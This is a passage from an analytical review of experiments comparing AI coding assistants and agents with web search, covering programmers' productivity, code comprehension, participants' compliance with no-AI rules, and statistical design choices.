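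Another possible explanation is that the chatbot's code was harder to read. Eight participants, mostly novices, said generated code differed from what they expected, for example because it used unfamiliar functions or was too complex. Errors in such code could take longer to find, even for someone who had studied it carefully. The researcher who planted the errors also probably knew how each participant had written the method, and could have unintentionally made some errors harder to spot.

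Researchers could easily test both possibilities by giving the same altered methods to people who had written none of them. If these people also took longer with the chatbot's code, at least part of the difference would come from the code itself or the planted errors.

Participants' impressions of the code may not be a good guide to how well they can find errors in it. One participant said a method they had not seen before was easier to understand than their own generated code because a human had written it, but an LLM had written both.

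### Ten minutes saved and half a minute lost

The chatbot saved 10 minutes and 10 seconds of writing on average, but the later search for errors took 30 seconds longer. At that rate, a programmer would have to search the method about 20 times to lose the time saved. The 30-second difference would probably shrink long before then, because each search would make the code more familiar.

The missed errors could cancel out the time saved. Participants missed 28 errors in the chatbot's code and 16 in their own, or about one more error for every three people. The saving would disappear if each additional missed error later took more than 28 minutes to deal with, and an error that reaches customers could easily take longer.

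However, a method that has passed its tests is unlikely to contain four errors. If it contained only one, and people missed the same share of errors, each additional missed error would have to waste almost two hours to cancel out the time saved. Using the chatbot therefore seems worthwhile for a short method that someone can read in two minutes, unless mistakes would have serious consequences.

Participants did not seem to spend the time they saved on extra checks. In the screen recordings, 27 ran the test suite when they had the chatbot and 25 when they did not. One described the process as "tests pass, zap, done", and ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially.

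We can't estimate the net time saved on a large system by multiplying these figures, which would give about 160 hours for a thousand such methods, even after the extra searching. In the experiment, participants could see the whole method, and an error was only a few lines from its cause. In a large system, a mistake in one file can cause a failure in another, so the programmer has to know how the parts fit together. Going from ten parts to a hundred raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 4,950.

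The time saved in writing might not carry over to larger projects either. METR's developers took longer with AI in projects they knew well. But part of the advantage of hand-written code would probably fade over time. Participants searched for errors in the same session, when they could still remember many of the lines they had typed. A year later, their own code might seem almost as unfamiliar as the chatbot's.

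Some participants expected the loss of understanding to grow with the size of the program. Three saw little or no difference for tasks this small but expected one in larger tasks. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

### People who leaned on the chatbot

Oertel and colleagues also looked at whether people who relied more on the chatbot understood their code less. They measured how many lines of the finished method also appeared in the chatbot's replies, and how much wording participants copied from the task description into their prompts. People who scored high on either measure tended to take longer per error, and those who scored high on both took especially long (p = 0.002 for the combination).

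This analysis is exploratory and tests several factors using one method from each of 35 people. Participants also chose how much to rely on the chatbot, so the link has the same weakness as the six patterns in the Trio trial.

In the same analysis, people who rated themselves as more experienced at coding with LLMs took longer per error (p = 0.017), so practice with LLMs did not seem to protect their understanding. The difference could also be due to the kind of people who become heavy users, or to chance.

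### Changing an existing program

Writing a new method requires little knowledge of the rest of a program, but adding a feature to an existing program usually requires more. In the experiment by Qiao and colleagues, 15 graduate students added features to a web application of 3,818 lines, with and without Copilot. When working without Copilot, they could apparently still use the web, because the researchers' list of activities includes reading web pages and pasting code from them.

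As described earlier, students passed more tests with Copilot but scored about the same on the quiz. Some quiz questions resembled the search for planted errors. One described a fault in the application and asked which function to look at to fix it. Scores on the questions about bugs did not differ significantly between conditions.

With so few students, a fairly large loss could have gone unnoticed. A rough calculation suggests that a true loss of 2 points out of 15 would also fit the data.

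Students whose test results improved most with Copilot tended to do worse than on their first quiz at predicting the effect of removing a piece of code (correlation −0.57, p = 0.026). We would expect this if they had let Copilot do the reasoning. But the p-value is 0.30 after correcting for the five types of question the researchers checked.

Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues used a larger program and a clearer search condition in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (2026). They randomly assigned 21 students to use either ChatGPT (GPT-4o) or only web search, documentation and Stack Overflow. The students had up to two hours to add user registration to an online shop with about 250 files, which meant changing at least five of them. They then added a login feature without the web or AI.

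Six of the 11 students with ChatGPT finished the first task, compared with four of the 10 in the search group. One student from the ChatGPT group and two from the search group finished the second. Comprehension scores, based on a sketch of the system and multiple-choice questions, averaged 0.59 with ChatGPT and 0.62 without, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers found no major difference between the groups, but the study was too small to rule one out. The confidence interval for the difference in comprehension runs from about 0.25 lower with ChatGPT to 0.2 higher. Several of the researchers also worked on the ten-person study by Anderson and colleagues, which used a very similar registration task, so the two studies may not be independent evidence.

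Alakmeh and colleagues argue that the averages hide large differences in how much people rely on AI. They classed eight students as "AI-steered", meaning they depended on AI to plan and carry out the work. Four of the five who had ChatGPT finished the first task, while none of the three without it did. The eight averaged 0.36 on comprehension, compared with 0.76 for ten students who formed their own understanding but often needed help with the code.

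The difference between these scores is partly circular, because the researchers used the students' sketches of the system both to help assign them to groups and as part of the comprehension score. A student who drew a poor sketch was therefore more likely both to be classed as AI-steered and to score low. The label also does not describe an effect of using AI in the experiment, since three of the AI-steered students did not have ChatGPT.

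Their success rates are more informative. Four students finished a realistic task with ChatGPT, but none of them finished a similar one alone. Most of the other students also failed the second task, including most who had never had access to ChatGPT, so the task's difficulty explains much of the four students' failure.

### Coding agents

An agent can change several files itself, so the programmer has even less reason to read the code. The clearest evidence on this comes from an experiment by Balepur and colleagues, in which 54 students built a game with either an agent or a deliberately limited chatbot. As in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, the students did not know they would have to answer questions about their code.

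| Type of question | With the agent | With the limited chatbot | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| Which names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The largest difference was in recognising their own code. On that question, students with the agent did little better than the 50% they would have scored by guessing. However, as in Bergh and colleagues' test, this may reflect memory more than understanding.

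Agent users were also worse at explaining what a piece of code was for, which is better evidence that they understood the code less. They were about as good as the others at predicting the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people can understand how a website behaves without knowing its code.

Students with the agent also had more code to understand. Their JavaScript files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 in the other group, partly because they had completed more of the game. Their comprehension was still lower after the researchers adjusted for how much of the task each student had completed, so unfinished work is unlikely to explain the difference.

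When the students extended their games without the agent, the advantages and disadvantages of having used it roughly cancelled out. In the researchers' statistical model, starting with more complete code raised the agent group's score on the new features by about 18 percentage points, while weaker comprehension lowered it by about 20. Overall, the agent group scored about 4 points higher, with a confidence interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher.

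The separate effects are less reliable than the overall one because Balepur and colleagues randomly assigned the tools, but not how well students understood their code. Able students may have understood their code better and also been better at adding features, in which case the model's estimate of how much comprehension itself helped would be too high.

Reviewing the agent's work more carefully may help. Students who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who accepted them automatically. The first group had also scored higher on a programming quiz at the start, but still averaged less than the students who had used the limited chatbot.

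*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides another example of developers producing working code that they could not explain well. Sixteen developers used an agent to add features to a program that converts formatted text into web pages. Half of them also had a diagram of how the program's parts fit together. All 48 attempts at the tasks passed their tests, but the median score on questions about the new features was 6 out of 16 with the diagram and 5.5 without it.

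The developers scored low even though they could look at the code while answering and had been given any time left over from each task to inspect it. But everyone had an agent, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better after writing the features themselves, and the questions may have been hard.

The tests may have discouraged developers from looking more closely. All eight developers who had the diagram admitted accepting at least some of the agent's changes without really checking them, but none would have accepted such changes unconditionally in a personal project.

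## What participants without AI may use, and whether they comply

Most of the experiments had a group without AI, though the study by Chou and colleagues did not. The help these groups could use ranged from a single website to anything online except an LLM.

| Experiment | Help without AI | Help with AI | AI added to search or replacing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | Search engine | GILT | Replacing |
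| Kumar and colleagues | Web search | A chatbot | Replacing |
| Bergh and colleagues | Google with its AI features turned off | ChatGPT | Replacing |
| Liu and colleagues | Stack Overflow only | ChatGPT | Replacing |
| Weber and colleagues | Any web page | Copilot or a chatbot, plus the same | Added |
| Peng and colleagues | Web search and any other usual source | Copilot, plus the same | Added |
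| METR's first trial | Search engines, but no generative AI | Any AI tool, plus the same | Added |
| Sullivan and colleagues | Google | ChatGPT, plus the same | Added |
| Oertel and colleagues | Any online resource except LLMs | A chatbot, plus the same | Added |
| Shen and Tamkin | Web search and written instructions | A chatbot, plus the same | Added |

An assistant will probably look better if the other group has less help. The table shows only what participants were allowed to use, and they may have used less. For example, Bergh and colleagues let students in the Google group work without searching. In the Trio trial, the instructions explained the concepts each task required, so some people in the search group may have hardly needed the web.

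### Adding AI or replacing search

An experiment measures the effect of adding AI to search if both groups can search, and the effect of replacing search with AI if only the group without AI can. These effects can differ, and one may even be positive while the other is negative.

Suppose a programmer can fix five of ten bugs with search alone, and four with a chatbot alone, including two she couldn't fix with search. With both, she can fix seven. She therefore fixes two more bugs if she adds the chatbot to search, but one fewer if she replaces search with it.

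This assumes that she always switches to the right tool. If she spends an hour following bad advice from the chatbot, as one student in the study by Anderson and colleagues did, she may fix fewer than seven bugs, or even fewer than five. An experiment that adds AI therefore also measures how well people choose between their tools.

People who have both an AI assistant and web search may also stop searching. Weber and colleagues kept the browser available in every condition because programmers normally have one. But few participants used it once they had an assistant, so in practice the experiment was close to a test of using an assistant instead of web search.

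AI groups have scored lower on tests of understanding or recall both in experiments that let them search the web and in experiments that didn't. In the Trio trial, the AI group could search the web, so lack of search can't explain their lower quiz scores. Lack of search might explain part of the recall gap that Bergh and colleagues found, because their ChatGPT group could not open Google.

It is also becoming harder to test AI as a replacement for web search, because many chatbots now search the web themselves. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compared several of these systems with Google. Two searched for every question, while others, including a version of GPT-4o, decided each time whether to search. Researchers who want to test a chatbot without search now have to turn this feature off.

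### Participants who used AI anyway

A ban on AI is hard to enforce when participants work on their own computers. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, with 39 people on a crowd-work platform, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, giving the instructions to an AI assistant and pasting in its answer. The researchers stated the ban more explicitly in the second pilot, with 107 people, but about 25% of the group without AI still broke it. Participants used AI for the quiz as well as the coding.

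We can't tell whether the stronger warning helped. If about half the people in each pilot were in the group without AI, roughly 7 of 20 broke the rule in the first pilot and 13 of 53 in the second. A difference that size could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.4).

The true rates of AI use may have been higher. The researchers identified it from the coding platform's records, which showed when people copied the instructions or pasted in code. Some participants in the first pilot also admitted using AI. Someone who read an answer on their phone and typed it in could have gone unnoticed.

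The first recruitment platform did not allow screen recording, so Shen and Tamkin switched to another. They ran two pilots there with 20 people each, and the recordings showed no AI use in the search group or during the quiz. But they had changed both the pool of participants and the monitoring, so we don't know which change improved compliance. For the main trial, they had recordings of everyone in the search group, which is good evidence of compliance, although they can't show what someone does on a phone.

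Some of Weber and colleagues' participants opened ChatGPT in the browser-only condition, even though they knew a researcher was watching them through screen sharing. The researchers excluded five of the 29 participants for either breaking the rules or completing none of the tasks, but do not report how many they excluded for each reason. At most 17% therefore broke the rules.

Oertel and colleagues had more control because participants worked one at a time on the researcher's computer, either in person or through remote access. This makes cheating harder but takes a lot of the researchers' time. METR found that some developers refuse to work without AI, so strict enforcement can also affect who takes part.

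### How hidden AI use changes the result

Suppose people would average 65% on a quiz after working with search and 53% after working with AI, a true difference of 12 points. If a quarter of the search group secretly uses AI and scores 53%, the group's average is

0.75 × 65 + 0.25 × 53 = 62%

The AI group still averages 53%, so the measured difference is only 9 points. More generally, if AI has the same effect on everyone:

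measured difference = true difference × (share of AI group using AI − share of search group using AI)

Participants who have an assistant but don't use it therefore shrink the measured difference too. If a tenth of the AI group didn't use it in the same example, the measured difference would be 12 × (0.90 − 0.25), or 7.8 points.

The experiment would need about 1.8 times as many participants to have the same chance of detecting a 9-point difference as a 12-point one. In the Trio trial, the effect size was 0.738, with a p-value of 0.010. If a quarter of the search group had used AI, the rate of cheating seen in the second pilot, we would expect the effect size to fall to about 0.55 and the p-value to rise to about 0.05, making the result borderline.

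Researchers who know how many people broke the rule can try to correct for it. In this example, they would divide 9 by 0.75 to recover 12. This works only if AI affects the rule-breakers as much as everyone else, and it may well affect them more. The rule-breakers in the first pilot had AI do the whole task, and people who did that in the main Trio trial scored well below the rest of the AI group.

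Suppose AI lowers the rule-breakers' scores by 20 points, while the average drop across all participants is still 12 points. The search group then averages 60%, and the measured difference is 7 points. Dividing by 0.75 gives about 9, so the correction recovers less than half of the 5 points lost.

Excluding participants who break the rule against using AI can create a difference between the groups where none exists. Suppose AI has no effect, and a quarter of the people in each group are weak programmers who score 45%, while the rest score 65%. Both groups average 60%. If the weak programmers in the search group use AI and the researchers exclude them, that group's average rises to 65%. The weak programmers in the AI group broke no rule and are still counted, so AI appears to lower scores by 5 points.

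Weber and colleagues largely avoided this problem because each participant worked in every condition, so excluding someone removed that person's results both with and without AI. Their estimate is still fair for the people who remain, but it may not apply to people who rely on ChatGPT so much that they won't work without it.

### AI answers in search results

Participants barred from using AI can now use it by accident, because Google shows an AI-written answer, called an AI Overview, above the links for some searches. Oertel and colleagues allowed search engines but banned LLMs, and a search that produces an AI Overview involves both.

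Some earlier experiments did not have this problem. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025) had 20 students learn about one topic with ChatGPT and another with Google. They say the two tools did not overlap at the time, but that recent versions of both blend search and AI.

How often people see a Google AI Overview depends heavily on what they type. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that they appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions, 9.5% of other queries, and 13.7% overall. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI*, however, states that most Google searches produce one. The two studies may have used different mixes of queries.

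Programmers who type a few keywords, like the student who searched for "ajax update php", may therefore see few AI Overviews, while those who are used to chatbots and type full questions will probably see many more. If a search condition leaves AI Overviews on, the participants who already use AI most could get the most help from it.

AI Overviews also seem to reduce how much people read on other sites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that, in searches from March 2025, people were less likely to click on a result and more likely to end their browsing session when an AI Overview appeared (p < 0.01 for both). For short keyword searches, the odds of a click were roughly half as high with an AI Overview as without one. The comparison was not randomised, and Google may show AI Overviews for questions that need less reading anyway. But if AI Overviews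 discourage clicking, participants in a search condition will spend less time comparing web pages, which is a large part of how search differs from using an assistant.

An AI Overview helps less than a coding assistant because it can't see the programmer's files. It would probably shrink the measured difference between the groups less than secret use of ChatGPT would.

### Taking the AI answers out

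One way to remove AI Overviews from Google results is to ask participants to add "-ai" to every query. *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) used this method in an eight-day field experiment that randomly assigned people to learn about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT group learned less on average. Because ChatGPT replaced Google in this experiment, the result doesn't show whether using both would also reduce learning.

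The researchers checked screenshots to make sure participants had added "-ai" to their searches. However, participants chose how many screenshots to upload, so the check may have missed searches where they forgot. Adding "-ai" can also affect the other search results, because Google leaves out pages containing a word typed after a minus sign. This hardly matters for meal planning, but it could hide useful pages from a programmer looking up an AI library.

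Bergh and colleagues turned off AI Overviews in the browser, so students didn't have to remember to type anything to avoid them. They wanted to separate ordinary search clearly from a chatbot, and accepted that this produced "a different experience than students encounter in general use".

Researchers can also build the results page themselves. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) describes a randomised trial about medical questions in which one group saw ordinary search results, another saw a similar page with an AI-written overview on top, and a third had the overview and a chatbot. This method lets researchers control exactly what appears and measure the effect of the overview separately. But participants have to use an unfamiliar search engine, which may be worse than Google.

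### Search engines in late 2026

Google is making AI harder to avoid in some settings. It has said that schools that don't want AI Overviews will lose access to Google Search (Carrillo, 2026, *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?*). Los Angeles school officials nevertheless disabled AI summaries in Google searches on school-issued devices in late November (ABC News, 2026, *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access*). Opposition from district leaders and policymakers is growing, according to *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026).

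Google also plans for its AI features in schools to guide students through problems step by step instead of giving quick answers, according to a company statement quoted in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* (Tangermann, 2026). If it does, an experiment that leaves these features on could compare a chatbot with something closer to a tutor, depending on which account participants use.

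The ordinary search page is changing too. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*, describes how Google turned a button on its home page into a switch between normal search and AI Mode, its AI search interface, in late November. But there are also signs of a move the other way. Steele (2026), in *Google spent months pushing AI mode*, reports that someone using a private browsing window saw a version of Google without AI Mode, though it was unclear why.

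These changes are a problem for any experiment that lasts several months. Two people in the same search condition may see different tools because one took part in October and the other in December. If researchers allow ordinary Google, they should at least record the results pages to check how much AI each participant saw.

### Is search without AI still a realistic comparison?

Removing AI from search makes it clearer whether AI caused a difference between the groups. If the search group also reads AI-written answers, similar quiz scores could mean that AI does no harm or that it harms both groups. Removing it also makes experiments from different years easier to compare, because AI Overviews will keep changing.

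But fewer programmers now work without AI. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of developers in its survey used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Most programmers still search the web, but usually alongside AI, so an experiment that forbids AI takes away a tool most normally use.

Participants may also be getting worse at searching without AI. A few students in the Google group treated the search engine like a chatbot, and Bergh and colleagues suggest this was because students increasingly rely on AI or never learned to use older search engines. If people are losing the skill, AI will seem to help more each year, even if the assistants don't improve. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving the search group a short practice session, as Nam and colleagues did with their tutorial for GILT.

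Seven of the participants interviewed by Oertel and colleagues said they avoid using LLMs to write code for hobby projects or when learning something new. A search condition without AI is still a useful comparison for people like them and for teachers deciding whether to allow AI.

The best design would give one group search without AI, another group ordinary search with AI Overviews, and a third group both ordinary search and a coding assistant. None of the experiments in the table did this. Suppose the groups averaged 65%, 61% and 53% on a quiz. A teacher who wants to know what students lose by using AI at all would look at the 12-point gap between the first and third groups. A company whose programmers already see AI Overviews would care more about the 8 points they lose when it adds an assistant.

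## How the choice of measure affects the result

Even with the right comparison group, the same behaviour can look like a gain, no difference or a loss, depending on what researchers measure and how they handle unfinished work.

### When time runs out

Suppose four people would need 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes to finish a task with web search, and four similar people would need 15, 20, 25 and 30 minutes with an AI assistant. The session ends after 35 minutes, so two people in the search group don't finish. The researchers can record 35 minutes for those two or leave them out.

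| How the researchers treat the times | Search average | AI average | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| True times, with no limit | 35 min | 22.5 min | 12.5 min |
| Unfinished times recorded as 35 minutes | 30 min | 22.5 min | 7.5 min |
| Only people who finished | 25 min | 22.5 min | 2.5 min |

Recording 35 minutes for people who did not finish treats someone who needed another 15 minutes as if they had just finished. Counting only finishers is worse here, because it removes the slowest people from only one group.

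With a 25-minute limit, the time saved among finishers disappears. One person finishes with search, in 20 minutes, and three finish with AI, in 15, 20 and 25 minutes, so both averages are 20. If the fastest AI user had needed 18 minutes instead of 15, the AI average would be 21, and the assistant would appear to slow people down by a minute, even though each AI user would still be faster than the searcher of the same rank.

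Researchers can avoid much of this by comparing ranks. If we pair each AI user with each searcher, the AI user is faster in 12 of the 16 pairs, slower in two and level in two. Capping the times at 35 minutes changes none of these results, because the two slowest searchers are still slower than everyone with AI. But ranks don't show how many minutes people saved. Researchers can also use survival analysis, which treats a capped time as "at least 35 minutes" instead of exactly 35. Medical researchers use these methods for patients who are still alive when a study ends.

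Helping people who are stuck reduces the number of unfinished tasks, but the result then depends partly on the help. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, a researcher could step in after ten minutes without progress to clarify the task or give a conceptual hint, but not to provide code. A researcher stepped in four times, and in three of those cases the student still didn't finish all the tasks.

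### Getting further can look slower

Average time per completed sub-task is misleading in a different way. Suppose the sub-tasks get harder, and everyone has 20 minutes.

| Sub-task | Time needed with search | Time needed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 4 min |
| 2 | 7 min | 6 min |
| 3 | 12 min | 8 min |

A programmer using search completes two sub-tasks in 12 minutes and runs out of time on the third. With AI, she completes all three in 18 minutes. She makes 50% more progress with AI, but her average time per completed sub-task is six minutes either way. This is because the AI average includes a hard sub-task that the search average leaves out. If the third sub-task had taken ten minutes with AI, the average would have risen to 6.7 minutes, even though the assistant would still have saved time on every sub-task.

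This may be why participants using GILT completed more sub-tasks without clearly finishing faster. The two measures are easy to confuse, and Mohamed and colleagues list the GILT experiment among those showing that assistants can reduce completion time.

One solution is to compare times only on work that everyone finished. *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025) does this for the first task, the only one that all participants completed. On average, they took 35% less time with Copilot (14 minutes) than without it (21.4 minutes). This comparison is fair, but it can't show whether Copilot helped more or less on the later tasks. Savings can differ between tasks, as in the example above, where the assistant saves 20% of the time on the first sub-task and 33% on the third.

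The same problem can affect tests of understanding. Oertel and colleagues measured time per error, and participants found more errors in the code they had written by hand. If the extra errors were harder to find, time per error understates how much better participants understood that code.

This measure can also reward giving up. If participants find nothing, their score is their whole search time, so someone who quit after one minute without finding an error would score 60 seconds, the same as someone who found all four errors in four minutes.

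### What a comprehension test captures

According to *Source Code Comprehension* (2023), researchers have in practice treated code comprehension as whatever their experimental tasks measure, so it is unclear whether different studies measure the same thing. *A Facet-Based Perspective on Code Comprehension Task Design* (Bartl, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that researchers use tasks without stating which mental demands those tasks are meant to test.

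The four main tests in the experiments comparing AI with search are quite different.

| Experiment | Test | When | Did participants expect it? | What helps most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | Three questions per task on what library functions do | After each task | Probably by the second task | Knowing what the functions are for |
| Shen and Tamkin | 14 questions on concepts, reading code and debugging | After both tasks | Yes | Understanding how the library behaves |
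| Bergh and colleagues | Ten open questions, without the code | At the end and 48 hours later | They knew there would be a follow-up | Remembering the solution, and general programming knowledge |
| Oertel and colleagues | Four planted errors in each method they wrote | After all the writing | No | Tracing the code, or remembering the original lines |

*Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* arranges tasks in levels, which helps to explain the differences. At the lower levels, people read the code, parse its structure and work out what individual instructions do. Comprehension itself is a higher level, where people can explain in abstract terms what the code is for. Using code without knowing how it works inside is a special case. The questions about GILT's library functions mostly test whether people could use them. A Trio question about when each task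 starts and ends tests whether people can follow the instructions, while one about what happens when a child task fails requires understanding the idea behind the library.

Recall of one's own solution doesn't fit into any of these levels. Suppose one programmer pastes in an assistant's solution and then reads about the library for ten minutes, while another types out an example from a web page without understanding it. The first would probably do better on the Trio quiz, but the second might remember more lines of code. If most AI users behaved like the first programmer and most searchers like the second, AI would raise quiz scores and lower recall scores.

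Even within one experiment, the result can depend heavily on which question participants are asked. When Balepur and colleagues compared an agent with a limited chatbot, the agent group scored 37 percentage points lower at recognising their own code but only one point lower at predicting the effect of a change.

Asking people how well they understand the code gives yet another result. Before the search for errors in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, 33 of the participants rated their understanding of each method they had produced. Twelve rated their hand-written code higher, three rated the chatbot's code higher, and 18 rated both the same. If neither kind of code were easier to understand, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen only about 4% of the time. Comparing medians misses this difference, because so many people chose the top rating that the median was 5 out of 5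 for both kinds of code.

### Length, timing and coverage

A short test makes real differences harder to see, because luck affects each person's score more. Reliability is the expected correlation between people's scores on two equivalent versions of a test. The measured effect size is the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability.

If AI lowered understanding by 0.7 standard deviations, the measured difference on a three-question quiz with a reliability of 0.4 would be only about 0.44. Using 12 questions of the same kind would raise the reliability to about 0.73 and the measured difference to about 0.6. The reliability of the three-question GILT quiz is unknown.

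The delay before a test can also differ between conditions. Participants in the error-finding experiment searched their methods in the order they had written them, to keep the gap between writing and searching as similar as possible for each method.

A surprise test measures what people learn while trying to finish the task, and an announced test measures more of what they can learn if they want to. Both are useful, but the announced test is probably more relevant to an employer whose staff will have to maintain the code.

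A test can also favour one group by covering material that the other never reached. Imagine five tasks and a quiz with equal numbers of questions on each. The AI group finishes all five tasks and answers 60% of the questions correctly. The search group finishes three, and gets 80% right on those but only 20% on the two it never reached. Its total is

0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56%

The AI group therefore appears to have learned more overall, scoring 60% against 56%, although it scored 60% against 80% on the material that both groups covered. This is why Shen and Tamkin cut their trial from five tasks to two and limited the quiz to those two. It was a good choice for comparing how much people learn from the same work, but it removes one way AI could help, by letting people cover more in the same time. A researcher could report both comparisons separately, since both are reasonable.

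### How many participants are enough?

A study with too few people will often find no significant difference even when there is one. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of passing it. Turning the formula round gives the smallest difference that a study of a given size will detect 80% of the time:

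d = 2.8 × √(2 / n)

With 26 people in each group, the Trio trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.78 standard deviations or more. That is about 4.4 of the 27 points on its quiz. For completion time, it is almost seven minutes, or more than a quarter of the search group's average, so the trial could easily have missed a saving that would matter at work.

The difference on the quiz was 0.74, slightly below 0.78, but still significant because a measured difference only has to exceed about 0.56 with groups of this size. If the true difference were 0.5, the trial would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting it, and any significant result in that direction would have overestimated the true difference.

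Effects on learning may well be smaller than 0.78 standard deviations. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes trials with a total of 1,222 participants, in which AI improved people's immediate performance but left them about 0.42 standard deviations worse once they had to work without it. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 89 people per group, and none of the main programming quiz experiments had close to that many.

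A poor test further increases the number of participants needed. In the earlier example, where the true difference was 0.7, researchers would need about 80 people per group with the three-question quiz and 44 with the 12-question one. Writing nine more questions would be much cheaper than recruiting the 72 extra programmers that the shorter quiz requires across both groups.

### What a within-subjects design gains

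When each participant works in both conditions, the formula becomes

d = 2.8 × √(2 × (1 − r) / N)

N is the total number of people, and r is the correlation between people's scores with search and their scores with AI. r is high if people who do well with search also tend to do well with AI. The table's figures are approximate, and very small studies need a few more people than it shows.

| Design | Difference detectable with 52 people | People needed to detect 0.5 |
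|---|---|---|
| Between-subjects | 0.78 | 126 |
| Within-subjects, r = 0 | 0.55 | 63 |
| Within-subjects, r = 0.5 | 0.39 | 32 |
| Within-subjects, r = 0.7 | 0.30 | 19 |

A within-subjects design needs half as many people as a between-subjects design, because each person provides two scores, even if those scores are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, it needs a quarter as many.

Experiments with these designs can still be too small to detect effects reliably. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants took 28% longer for each error in the chatbot's code. Given the standard error of that estimate, an experiment of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a slowdown of about 40%. If the true slowdown is 28%, a repeat with another 35 people would have about an even chance of a significant result.

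### What carryover costs

The gain in precision depends on the first condition affecting the second by the same amount, whichever comes first. Suppose people average 65% on a quiz after working with search and 57% after working with AI. Those who start with search get used to reading code closely, which raises their score after the AI task by 6 points. For those who start with AI, the first task has no effect on their score after the search task.

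The search average is still 65%, but the AI average is now 60%, halfway between 57% and 63%, so the measured loss is 5 points instead of 8. Counterbalancing doesn't remove this error, which is always half the difference between the two carryover effects. If both effects were 6 points, they would cancel out.

Researchers can avoid carryover by using only each person's first task, but that makes the experiment between-subjects again. With 52 people, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect would rise back to 0.78, so running twice as many tasks would not have improved precision.

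Checking for unequal carryover first doesn't help much, because the check is far less sensitive than the main comparison. It compares the total scores of people who used the tools in different orders, and those totals vary a lot from person to person. With 52 people and a correlation of 0.5, the carryover effects would have to differ by about 1.3 standard deviations for the check to detect the difference 80% of the time. A difference that large would shift the result by about 0.67 standard deviations, more than the 0.39 the experiment could detect.

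Researchers therefore mostly have to rely on judgement. Oertel and colleagues allowed for an overall effect of order in their statistical model, but not for unequal carryover, because they didn't expect any. That seems reasonable for three short, largely unrelated methods, but it would be much harder to defend for two tasks that use the same unfamiliar library. A between-subjects design is usually better for studying learning, even though it needs more people.

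### 187 measures of productivity

Studies in the wider literature on productivity also measure it in many different ways. Wittig and Mailach found 187 measures in 45 papers and industry reports, ranging from the number of code changes to how tired developers feel, with a typical study using only five. They judged the studies too different to combine in a meta-analysis.

Time was the most common category, but studies often measured it in ways that can't be compared directly. They reported task completion time in seconds, minutes, hours or percentage changes, and some asked developers to rate it or describe it in interviews. Wittig and Mailach conclude that such results can usually show only whether people got faster or slower, not by how much.

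The 12 studies in Mohamed and colleagues' review that measured time did so in different ways. Nine were laboratory experiments that timed specific tasks. Of the other three, one estimated the effort for a whole project in person-days, and another measured how long issues stayed open. An issue can sit untouched for a week before a developer spends ten minutes on it, so an assistant that halved those ten minutes would hardly change how long the issue stayed open.

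Much of the evidence in their review comes from what people say about themselves. Of the 39 studies, 35 used surveys or interviews. Sixteen included an experiment with users, and ten of those added only a survey. Fifteen of the 39 were laboratory experiments and nine were field studies, in which researchers observed normal work without changing anything. Only two were field experiments, which change something in a real workplace and measure the effect.

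This matters because self-reports tend to be more favourable to AI. Wittig and Mailach classified 167 results from studies that explicitly examined productivity:

| Type of result | Number | Positive | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers perceived | 90 | 71% | 17% | 7% |
| Objective measurements | 77 | 55% | 30% | 14% |

The remaining few were mixed. The gap between the two rows is statistically significant, but several results often came from the same paper, so the test makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The two types of result also came partly from different studies, with different tools and tasks. METR's first trial is better evidence that perceptions can be wrong, because the same developers felt faster but were slower.

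Some questionnaires cannot distinguish a loss of productivity from no change. A developer who disagrees that "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may have noticed no change or may have become less productive. A scale from "much slower" to "much faster", with "no change" in the middle, would separate the two.

Both reviews contain little about understanding. Wittig and Mailach excluded studies whose participants were all students, which ruled out many of the experiments that included a quiz or recall test. Their findings mainly concern developers' output and experience of work.

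Using more measures can reveal more of an assistant's effects, but it also raises the chance of a false positive. If an assistant had no effect and a study tested five unrelated measures at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Researchers can limit this by naming their main measure before the study begins, or by using a stricter threshold when they test several.
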